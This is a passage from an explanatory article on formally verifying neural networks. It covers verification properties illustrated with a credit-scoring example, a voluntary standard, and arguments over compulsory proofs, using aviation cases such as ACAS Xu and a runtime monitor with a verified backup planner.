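| Stability | Does the decision stay the same throughout a set of inputs? | Yes, for Ana, if each figure changes by less than 0.2 |
| Sensitivity | How much can the output vary? | If Ana's figures change by up to 0.1 each, her score ranges from 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Relevance | How much does each input affect the output? | Near Ben, income and debt have equal and opposite effects on the score |
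| Reachability | Can the output enter a given range? | No score can exceed 0.5 |

The standard gives developers and auditors a shared vocabulary and requires them to state the set of inputs that a claim covers. It does not set a pass mark. A company can follow it carefully and prove stability only for changes too small to matter, so a customer or regulator still has to specify how large a change the system must tolerate. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

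### Should proof be compulsory?

Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical uses, which goes further than the current rules. A law could require a proof for every high-risk model, but developers might then choose models and properties because they are easy to prove. A network that approves every applicant is perfectly robust, but it is useless to a bank. Article 15 would exclude that network because it also requires accuracy, but less extreme cases are harder to exclude. For example, a developer might accept more mistakes on ordinary photographs to get a guarantee of robustness to small changes in pixel values, even if fog is the greater risk.

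Cofer's survey of possible uses in aviation supports this concern. He expects engineers can verify networks with a few numerical inputs, such as those used to measure fuel or in the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. But engineers have other ways to do these tasks and use networks mainly to save memory or computing time. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, compress a table of more than two gigabytes into less than three megabytes. Networks are most useful for interpreting images, where they are also hardest to verify. Compulsory proof could therefore limit networks mainly to the uses where they are least needed.

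One reply is that this restriction is reasonable when a failure could destroy an aircraft. Engineers already accept limits on how they write critical flight software because those limits make the software checkable. The required evidence can also depend on the risk. When a function's failure would have only minor effects, Cofer suggests treating the network as a black box and testing whether it meets its requirements. For small networks in critical roles, he would require a justification that they have no unintended behaviour, which could come from formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data.

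Another reply is that the proof can cover the software around the network instead of the network itself. In a demonstration by Collins and Boeing, a network and a conventional backup program each planned a way to avoid another aircraft. A separate monitor program predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. The tests included a deliberately defective network. If the monitor and the backup are simple enough to verify, the aircraft can use a network that is too complex to verify.

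This works for collisions because engineers can specify a minimum distance and calculate whether a plan keeps to it. A bank could add a monitor that sends some of the network's refusals to a credit officer, but it would detect unfair treatment of group 1 only if someone had first chosen a fairness specification.
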